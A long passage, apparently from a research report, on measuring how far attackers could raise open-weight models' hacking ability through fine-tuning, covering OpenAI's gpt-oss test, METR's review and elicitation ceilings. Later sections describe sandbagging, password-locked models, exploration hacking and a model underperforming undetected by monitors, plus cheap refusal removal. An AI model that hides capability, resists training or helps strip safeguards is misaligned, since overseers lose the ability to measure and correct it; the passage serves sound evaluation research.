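| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

The overall gain of 11.4 percentage points means 37 more challenges solved. On Cybench the gain is only five challenges, and the untrained scores there look noisy. A smaller Qwen3 model solved 12.5% before training, more than twice as many as the 32-billion-parameter one. The evidence of improvement is much stronger for school and university puzzles.

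Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran real challenges in the second study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, and kept only the attempts that a program confirmed as successful. Training on 486 of these raised scores on the same three tests by up to 9.9 points, and the best model reached 31.9%. The first study reached 33.4% by training on simulated attempts, almost 20 times as many. Checking that examples work may therefore make up for having far fewer of them, though the studies also drew their examples from different challenges.

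Some of the gain in such studies has little to do with hacking. *Cyber-Zero* includes a small model that other researchers had already trained heavily on software engineering. It solved none of the challenges before the new training and 16.7% afterwards. Zhuo and colleagues read its earlier attempts and found that it had basic trouble following instructions, which the training must have fixed before any security skill could show. To detect this problem, an evaluator can check how often the model's attempts before the new training end in malformed commands or loops.

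The examples also limit what a model can gain from imitation. Most of the simulated attempts in *Cyber-Zero* came from DeepSeek-V3, and the best trained model reached about DeepSeek-V3's level. This is useful to an attacker who wants similar ability in a smaller, cheaper model, but it doesn't show that imitation could improve the strongest available model much. A medium-sized Qwen3 model trained on a tenth of the challenges solved 58.2% of the high-school puzzles, down from 60.4% before training.

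Training and retrying can reinforce each other. On the university challenges, the medium-sized model solved 2.0% in one attempt and 3.0% within two before training, and 7.7% and 9.6% after it. Training raised its score more than a second attempt did, and the trained version solved more than the untrained one at every number of attempts up to five.

These models were small by the standards of 2026 and had a lot to gain from learning the basics. A model that can already keep a long attack going has less to learn from this kind of training, so an evaluator shouldn't simply add 11 points to a current model's score to allow for an attacker's fine-tuning.

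### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what any teacher could demonstrate, but it takes more resources than imitation because the model must make many full attempts, each against a working target.

Reinforcement learning will struggle with tasks that the model rarely solves. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at a task before each round of training. If its chance of success is 5%, at least one attempt will succeed in 64% of the rounds, so the model will often have something to learn from. If its chance is 0.1%, that happens in only 2% of the rounds. If it has no chance, a simple pass-or-fail check teaches it nothing. Trainers can address this by starting with easier tasks, giving credit for partial progress or first training the model on successful attempts by others, but all of these take preparation.

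The check for success also has to match what the evaluator wants to measure. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it didn't properly use the flaw it had been given. In many such cases, models had come across another flaw that was easier to exploit. Checking only for the flag would reward all 210 captures. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model can break in by any route, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw it used, but it is a poor way to train or measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw.

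Faulty tasks also waste training. Zhuo and colleagues found and fixed problems in 6% of the challenges in existing CTF collections while preparing their tests for *Cyber-Zero*. A model can't solve a challenge that a configuration error has made impossible, however long it trains, and it may learn to look for errors that make the flag easy to find.

There is less published evidence on how much reinforcement learning adds to hacking scores. Wei and colleagues didn't try it, though they mention that a more sophisticated attacker might. The two Amazon studies relied on supervised fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, but the model still did worse at hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year.

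### What a developer's specialised training has added

OpenAI's security models are the best available guide to what a well-funded company can gain from training a strong model for hacking. OpenAI reports only the effect of the whole process, so readers can compare each specialised model with the general model it was built from, but can't tell how much each kind of training contributed.

| General and specialised model | Test | General | Specialised |
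|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym, earlier version | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Finding flaws in websites | 32% | 40.3% |

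The gains range from about 2 to 14 percentage points, and some of them may come from fewer refusals. OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), so its large gain on ExploitGym could reflect both. The evidence for a real increase in skill is stronger for GPT-6 Cyber, because Help Net Security reports that it beat Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse.

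Specialised training can also lower a score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench with 300 turns, although the gap narrowed with 600. But it was better at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. An evaluator who ran only one of the first two tests could have concluded that the training had failed.

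A new general model has recently raised hacking scores more than specialised training has. Astra scored 12 points higher than Sol on ExploitGym, about twice GPT-6 Cyber's gain over Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which are built on real systems, while Sol solved 34. If open-weight models improve in similar jumps, an attacker with a modest training budget may gain more by waiting for the next release than by training the current one.

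The comparison probably understates what an attacker could gain, because OpenAI was building a product for defenders and wanted GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits customers set. In a test designed to tempt it, the model left an out-of-bounds service alone 99.93% of the time, even without special instructions. An attacker could train the model only to break in.

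## The test of gpt-oss-120b before its release

OpenAI used most of these methods in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues tested the larger model to learn how it compared with existing models and how much an attacker could improve it after downloading it.

OpenAI's framework tracks severe risks from biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. The team trained one copy of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the High capability level in that area, and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

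### The attacker and OpenAI's stand-in

The study considers an attacker who is technically skilled, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect training data on hacking, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further once it was released.

OpenAI simulated this attacker with the same reinforcement-learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have anything as good, so the test probably used better training techniques than most of them could. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI also matched the attacker's spending, because Wallace and colleagues report the budget they assumed for the attacker but not how much computing they used.

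OpenAI began by making a helpful-only version of the model, which refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general tests. It then worked on making the model better at biology or hacking.

### Easier puzzles for training, harder ones for the test

For the hacking copy, the team collected CTF challenges from public competitions and sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, leaving some uncategorised. They trained the model on the 264 challenges not labelled professional, which covered areas such as cryptography, forensics, web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

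A model that practises on the same puzzles for too long can keep improving on them while getting worse at new ones, so the team decided when to stop training by checking the model's score on Cybench, a separate set not used for training. They first removed the Cybench challenges that also appeared in their other sets. They kept the professional puzzles for the final test, so that a high score there would show skill rather than memory.

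Leaving the hardest puzzles out of training is good experimental practice, but an attacker who only wants the best possible hacking model has no reason to do it. OpenAI's copy was therefore trained on easier material than an attacker's copy might be, and the evaluators could have fixed this only by finding more professional-level puzzles to train on.

The model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed, and it could browse the web. It could have found solutions there, because players often post them after a competition. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to search several times for every website that held a solution or the source code for one of the challenges, and they blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page that contained the real flag or the name of the challenge, except for a few challenges named after ordinary security terms. They didn't see the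 model cheat with its browser.

The team also used five cyber ranges, rating four easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to break into an online shop and move between several machines. Tasks in the easy ones included gaining extra privileges on a small network and taking remote control of an isolated machine. The team expected a security professional to complete all five ranges and most of the puzzles, but nobody measured how well people do on these tests.

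Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3's, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity. If gpt-oss still trailed o3 after hacking training, it was presumably below High too. This inference holds only if the tests rank models in roughly the same order as real attacks would. The researchers accept that a good score would not prove that a model is High, but argue that a poor score is strong evidence that the model lacks skills an autonomous attacker needs.

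### A slight gain on puzzles and none on the ranges

The hacking copy did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored about three percentage points below o3. Both models had 12 attempts at each puzzle, and one success was enough to count it as solved.

The error bars are probably too narrow. The team calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the attempts at each puzzle and recalculating the score. This accounts for luck in the attempts but not for the choice of puzzles, and a different set of professional puzzles could have given a different result. The paper also labels the error bars 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90% of the recalculated scores. The training may have had no effect on professional puzzles, or a modest effect that this test was too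 small to confirm.

On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. This is good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out a long attack by itself in 2025, but it says little about the effect of the training, because a model that went from failing at the first step to failing at the last would still score zero. AISI avoids this problem on "The Last Ones" by counting the steps a model completes, and scoring these ranges the same way might have shown some progress.

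Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the hacking score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, an early version of o3, but this didn't help. They also had gpt-oss propose several next actions at each step and choose the best, which helped a little. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model level with o3. The team describes this part of the work as brief, so a longer effort might have gained more.

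An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, the team fitted a curve to the model's scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to fail the same puzzle repeatedly for the same reason. If α is 1, every retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and if α is smaller, each retry helps less than the one before. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional puzzles after 367 attempts.

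Wallace and colleagues call the figure of 367 attempts a naive estimate. A caption elsewhere in their paper mentions hundreds of attempts for a target of 50%, so "hundreds" is safer to remember than 367. Money would hardly be an obstacle, since 367 attempts would cost about $440 at $1.19 each, AISI's 2026 estimate for a long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The team points out that the difficulty is going unnoticed on a live network.

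### Why the biology copy improved more

The biology copy gained much more from its training, mostly because it stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser well. It beat human experts on the questions that the released model had refused, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Neither change helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its score. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress in only 4%. This may be partly because the websites most likely to contain the answer were blocked. An attacker trying to exploit a known flaw could read whatever other people had published about it.

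Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made mistakes in using its tools and ignored useful hints. It also gave up on promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed. These are failures of general agentic skill, the ability to carry a long task through with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this skill, so the team was not surprised that extra training on hacking puzzles added little.

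This explanation is plausible, but it suggests an attack that they didn't try. If poor general skills were holding the model back, an attacker might do better to use the budget to train it on long tasks of every kind and leave hacking puzzles for later. The model may have had room to improve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and other long tasks. Beam's scores rose with computing power and showed no sign of a plateau.

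Training on that scale would be far beyond the seven-figure budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study, though. Reflection AI used 10,500 chips. If they all ran for the full four weeks, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or 19 times what a million dollars would rent in October 2026, and the chips were newer than the H100.

### What OpenAI left out

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their result might be too low. Their training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffold was basic, and other researchers had already got better results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of the job to helper agents. They also didn't give the model further general training on large amounts of text, which might have added knowledge that practice on puzzles can't.

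For biology, the team compared their trained copy of gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they tested without similar training. An attacker could have trained those models too, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. Overstating the relative danger is a fairly safe error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

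For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, which nobody outside the company could download. The study can therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was below High, but it provides very little evidence about marginal risk in hacking, because it doesn't show what attackers could already do with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. An evaluator arguing that a release adds little risk needs to run the best existing open-weight models through the same tests, ideally after the same training.

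OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained copies did not reach High in either field. The company then released gpt-oss, but not the trained copies. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases that each add only a little could together bring open-weight models to High or Critical.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method, among them METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, which had been given similar training. OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so METR could suggest changes to them.

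In its review, METR could recommend better elicitation or more tests, but only if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That probably ruled out slow work such as building a realistic new cyber range. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table shows eight as adopted, including five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. METR considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other.

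None of METR's urgent recommendations was about hacking alone. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts. The others asked OpenAI to describe the attacker's resources more clearly, to separate refusals from real failures, and to show how scores in both biology and hacking changed with more computing power at test time. These priorities make sense, since OpenAI's models were closest to High in biology, but as a result METR's published comments contain little specific criticism of the hacking experiments.

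OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation about its criteria for High. METR wanted to know which scores would put a model at that level and why. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Although an outsider can check that gpt-oss did worse than o3, they can't tell how far either model was from the High threshold.

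Confidentiality made this harder to follow up. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says that its conclusions didn't change, but it made one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because drafts are confidential. The public therefore can't learn what changed on the point that METR found unsatisfactory. An organisation that commissions such a review can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand that the reviewer may publish the criteria and any later changes to them.

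OpenAI also didn't ask METR whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than the study assumed an attacker would have. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. A security company could also retrain the model to find software flaws and publish the weights, without meaning any harm.

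There is some support for treating this as a serious omission. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, published guidance on open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers attackers with as much money, data and computing power as a developer.

### Why the scores no longer apply

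OpenAI's findings about gpt-oss are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, o3 was a useful comparison because it was one of the best models available and still well below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats even the smallest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, and by September OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical. So a new open-weight model could score below the best closed models and still be High.

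No model in the gpt-oss study finished any of its five small ranges without hints. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has since completed a different range, AISI's 32-step attack, in one of ten attempts.

Hacking training has since produced a much larger gain than OpenAI found. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained Qwen 3.5, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, on security work. With one attempt and one hour per task, the model's score on CyberGym rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Both versions used the same tools and scaffold, so the training is the likely cause. The gain was also larger than those in the two Amazon studies of mostly smaller models.

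The same researchers gave GLM-5.2 written guidance on analysing flaws, without changing its weights. It scored 46.5% in 15 minutes per task with the guidance, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. The guidance saved a useful amount of time, but the gain in score was small compared with Qwen's gain from training.

Z.ai's own models are another example. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai trained it further with more tasks and more computing power. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the extra training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.3 also solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported that the model's hacking ability had risen faster than the company had expected.

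These results don't show that OpenAI's experiment was wrong. Z.ai had a developer's resources and was training for coding and other long tasks as well as security. *CyberFactory* used a different model and a test in which testers point the model to a known flaw. Scores on CyberGym also depend heavily on the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% in *CyberFactory* and 77.2% in Z.ai's own tests, so scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one study.

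The newer models may have made better use of security training because they had already overcome the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Another possibility is that their training material was larger or more similar to the test. Nobody has separated these effects. For now, an evaluator should treat OpenAI's small gain as a result about one model in 2025 and repeat the training on any new model.

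### Whether anyone has repeated the test

There is no clear public example of a developer running a comparable test before releasing an open-weight model in 2026. In August, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported training it, before release, as an attacker would. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025, so it is weaker evidence about later releases.

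Tse and colleagues, in a framework that Z.ai staff helped write, call malicious fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also want developers to test again after any material change in training methods, even when the underlying model stays the same, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of open weights, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

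Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai selected security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before it published the model's weights. They don't mention any attempt to train the model to carry out attacks.

Some developers have published other kinds of hacking tests. Reflection AI, for example, evaluated Beam for offensive hacking and had Irregular test it independently. Such evaluations are comparable with the gpt-oss study only if somebody first trains the model as an attacker would. OpenAI came close to this when it assessed a closed model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, after specialised security training. It rated the model High but not Critical, the same as the general model it came from, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). But OpenAI was training a product for defenders, and it kept control of the weights.

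The most relevant test of a 2026 open-weight model was run by a competitor after the model's release. On 29 September, Anthropic published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which it had modified to weaken its refusals. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the modification took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by only a few percent.

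Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test of complete takeover of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous, but its findings on hacking fit with those of CAISI, which twelve days earlier had rated GLM-5.3 among the strongest open-weight models for hacking.

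Anthropic spent less than $5,000 on the modification, and there is no report that it then trained GLM-5.3 for hacking. Its evaluation is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could do cheaply with the published weights, but it doesn't show how much capability the attacker in OpenAI's study could add with a seven-figure budget.

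## Whether the highest score found is really a ceiling

The best score an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on what the model can reach. To call it a ceiling, the evaluator needs a separate argument that attackers will do no better.

Testing more attacks can't replace that argument, because there are too many to test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Attackers can also change the model's weights and tools.

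An attacker might beat the evaluator's score by teaching the model something the evaluator didn't. To rule this out, the evaluator has to compare their own skill, data and computing power with the attacker's. But the model may also have had the ability all along without showing it, because it was sandbagging or for a duller reason, such as an unfamiliar prompt format. The argument that training would have exposed such an ability has three premises:

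1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so the model earns less reward or strays further from the examples it should copy.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test.

If all three hold, the trained model's score should be close to the best it could already do. A developer wouldn't need this argument if it could show that the model can't sandbag. That is no longer easy for the strongest models, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it.

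### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can't easily check these premises on ordinary models, because nobody knows what abilities an ordinary model is failing to show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with a hidden ability of known size. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers can measure the model's full ability with the password, then test how much of it each elicitation method recovers without the password.

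On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model so little to learn from. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on similar models and found that fine-tuning generally worked best, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

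AISI then ran an adversarial version of the exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team first had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and it judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

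Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it is defined relative to a true capability that may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes. Removing it was much easier, since training on one correct demonstration of a test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that task. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 percentage points in one case, which confused the investigators. An evaluator looking for a ceiling doesn't need to know why a score rose, because an attacker could get the same increase.

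### Training on the right tasks

The AISI contest also shows that training can fail to expose sandbagging if the model doesn't underperform on the training tasks. One sandbagger underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on a science question raised its score on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school hacking puzzles, by 17 points. The other underperformed only on InterCode-CTF. Training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, and the investigators judged it honest.

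Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration of a hacking puzzle would have raised that model's score by about 35 points. The investigators had run out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools. Realistic hacking tests nearly always involve tools, so an evaluator in a hurry could easily skip the same training.

When the investigators trained the models to comply with harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared, but no model's test performance improved and most scores fell. Earlier studies had reported more success, often with training material closer to the test. A helpful-only version of a model may therefore still score below its full ability.

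Greenblatt and colleagues found more encouraging results when the model was underperforming across a whole subject. Training it on one area of mathematics restored its performance in the others, often even when different areas had different passwords. But training it in a subject where it had never underperformed didn't help much.

When there are only a few tasks, splitting them at random between training and testing doesn't guarantee that the training set includes those on which the model holds back. Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set, so training may never correct the problem.

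In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI kept all the professional puzzles for the final test. A model that held back only on them could have kept doing so after the training. There is no evidence that gpt-oss did this, but a later evaluator with enough hard puzzles could use some for training and the rest for the final test.

### Penalising anything less than the model's best

The second premise fits hacking better than most other fields, because a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Imitation training is weaker here, since it rewards a model for matching its teacher even if the model could do better.

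Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with password-locked models, which are trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. After fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, the locked models scored higher than the weaker model but often far below their own scores with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out Claude 3's hacking ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues write that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests. Evaluators will often face this problem with the best model available, because no stronger model exists to provide the training answers.

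Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but it penalises only what the check measures. A model that could break in within five minutes but takes an hour still gets full reward from a pass-or-fail check. An evaluator worried about fast or quiet attacks has to reward speed or stealth as well as success.

### When reinforcement learning fails

The third premise is weakest for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's hidden coding ability if the model was already solving some problems. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never answered correctly.

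A model might also avoid successful approaches on purpose, so that training never finds them. Jang and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They trained 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to do it in particular contexts. One passed about 65% of coding tests normally and about 20% in the context where it held back. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. In a biology experiment modelled on OpenAI's gpt-oss study, another model's accuracy fell in the evaluation context even though training rewarded correct answers.

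These results show that a training curve can be flat because the model isn't trying, though an evaluator would naturally conclude that it lacks the skill.

Training a model to imitate examples of good work is a useful cross-check on the highest score found. When Jang and colleagues trained the same models this way, the hidden ability quickly returned, and accuracy in the biology experiment rose from 80% to 98%. The coding examples came from a smaller model, so an evaluator may not need a more capable model to supply them. Training was also harder to resist when the scoring gave partial credit, which is another reason to count the steps a model completes in a cyber range.

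OpenAI tried both kinds of training on gpt-oss, and imitating a stronger model's successful attempts didn't help with hacking. This is stronger evidence against a large hidden ability than if only reinforcement learning had failed to raise the score. But the demonstrations may not have covered the hardest puzzles, so a large hidden ability is still possible.

There is less evidence that models would resist training without anyone teaching them to. Jang and colleagues let 12 leading models find files about their supposed training, including the pass mark, and had another model judge their behaviour. The judge classed 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files gave full information and 17.9% when they gave the least. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it, and Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't engage in exploration hacking spontaneously. In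 an experiment without such files, exploration hacking was rare unless the instructions encouraged it.

Researchers can also recover ability without further training, by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance in eleven password-locked models. The right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, and an evaluator of an ordinary model wouldn't know the cause. The method is still a useful check on fine-tuning results because it works so differently.

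In nearly all these studies, researchers deliberately caused the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

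Such studies also provide little evidence about what an attacker could achieve by teaching the model something new. The password score measures the most the model can do with what it has already learned, and Greenblatt and colleagues state that it doesn't account for better tools or very large training runs. Even a perfect recovery method would therefore solve only part of the evaluator's problem.

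### Using weight changes to predict weaker attacks

Fine-tuning can also help evaluators of closed models, whose customers can only send prompts. Che and colleagues asked whether an evaluator who changes a model's weights could predict how well prompt attacks would work, including attacks the evaluator hasn't seen.

One study tested 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget dangerous biology. One forgetting method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about chance level. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. Attacks that changed the model itself brought the score back to 66%.

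Che and colleagues also compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then supplied a private attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60.

Fine-tuning therefore usually errs on the high side as an estimate of what prompts can achieve, but it isn't a guaranteed maximum. On the original Llama model, which hadn't been trained to forget anything, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best change to the model reached 71%. The study also covered only one small model family and mostly one subject, so its success rate can't be assumed to hold for long hacking tasks.

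Showing that a fine-tuned model outscores every prompt attack is less informative for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune it too and may do it better than the evaluator. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many weight-changing attacks into one toolkit, which makes it easier for evaluators to try methods other than their own.

### What zero successes can show

Even with good elicitation, a few failures can't show that a model is incapable. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

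(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five attempts, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. A model that succeeds almost half the time would fail five attempts in a row about one time in 20.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The limit falls roughly as 3/n, so an evaluator who wants to halve it needs about twice as many attempts.

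An attacker who can retry makes the evaluator's job much harder. If the evaluator has seen n failures and the attacker will make m attempts, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ = 1 − 0.05^(m/n)

If all the evaluator's attempts fail and the attacker will make the same number, the upper confidence limit on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%, however large that number is. To lower the limit to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make. Half a million dollars would buy an attacker about 11,000 long runs with GLM-5.2, so the evaluator would need about 640,000 failed runs. If the attacker can retry freely, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a step that the model consistently fails, with an explanation of why.

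The calculation also depends on what counts as an independent attempt. gpt-oss solved none of its five ranges without hints. If those ranges were a random sample of similar ones, the model might still be able to solve up to 45% of such ranges. Running it again on the same five would reveal more about them but very little about other networks.

Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert human tester who tries a hundred approaches, each based on the last, has made one independent attempt. A second independent attempt requires starting from scratch, preferably with a different person.

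Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of tasks in each group of near-copies and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. For example, if an evaluator makes 100 puzzles, 25 from each of four templates, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The puzzles then count as roughly 29 independent ones, so the upper limit after 100 failures is nearer 10% than 3%.

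This arithmetic doesn't help if the elicitation method doesn't work. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a procedure detects a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If a model is initially judged 50% likely to be dangerous, one negative result lowers the probability to 10%. If the procedure detects only 30% of dangerous models, with the same false alarm rate, the probability falls only to 44%.

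A password-locked copy of the model, trained to show a known hacking ability only when given a password, could serve as the control. If the evaluator's training can't recover that ability without the password, failing to find hacking ability in the real model means very little. Even if the training does recover it, the same failure would not be conclusive, since the real model might recognise the test and behave differently from the control.

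### Signs of a weak test

A reader who sees only the published result can still look for signs that the evaluators stopped too soon, such as a score that was still rising when training ended. Evaluators should publish the whole curve of score against training and say how much the last doubling of training added. If it added six points, another doubling could plausibly add several more, and the final score is a poor estimate of the limit. A flat curve is better evidence that the score is near the limit, but it is much more convincing if scores have levelled off under both imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

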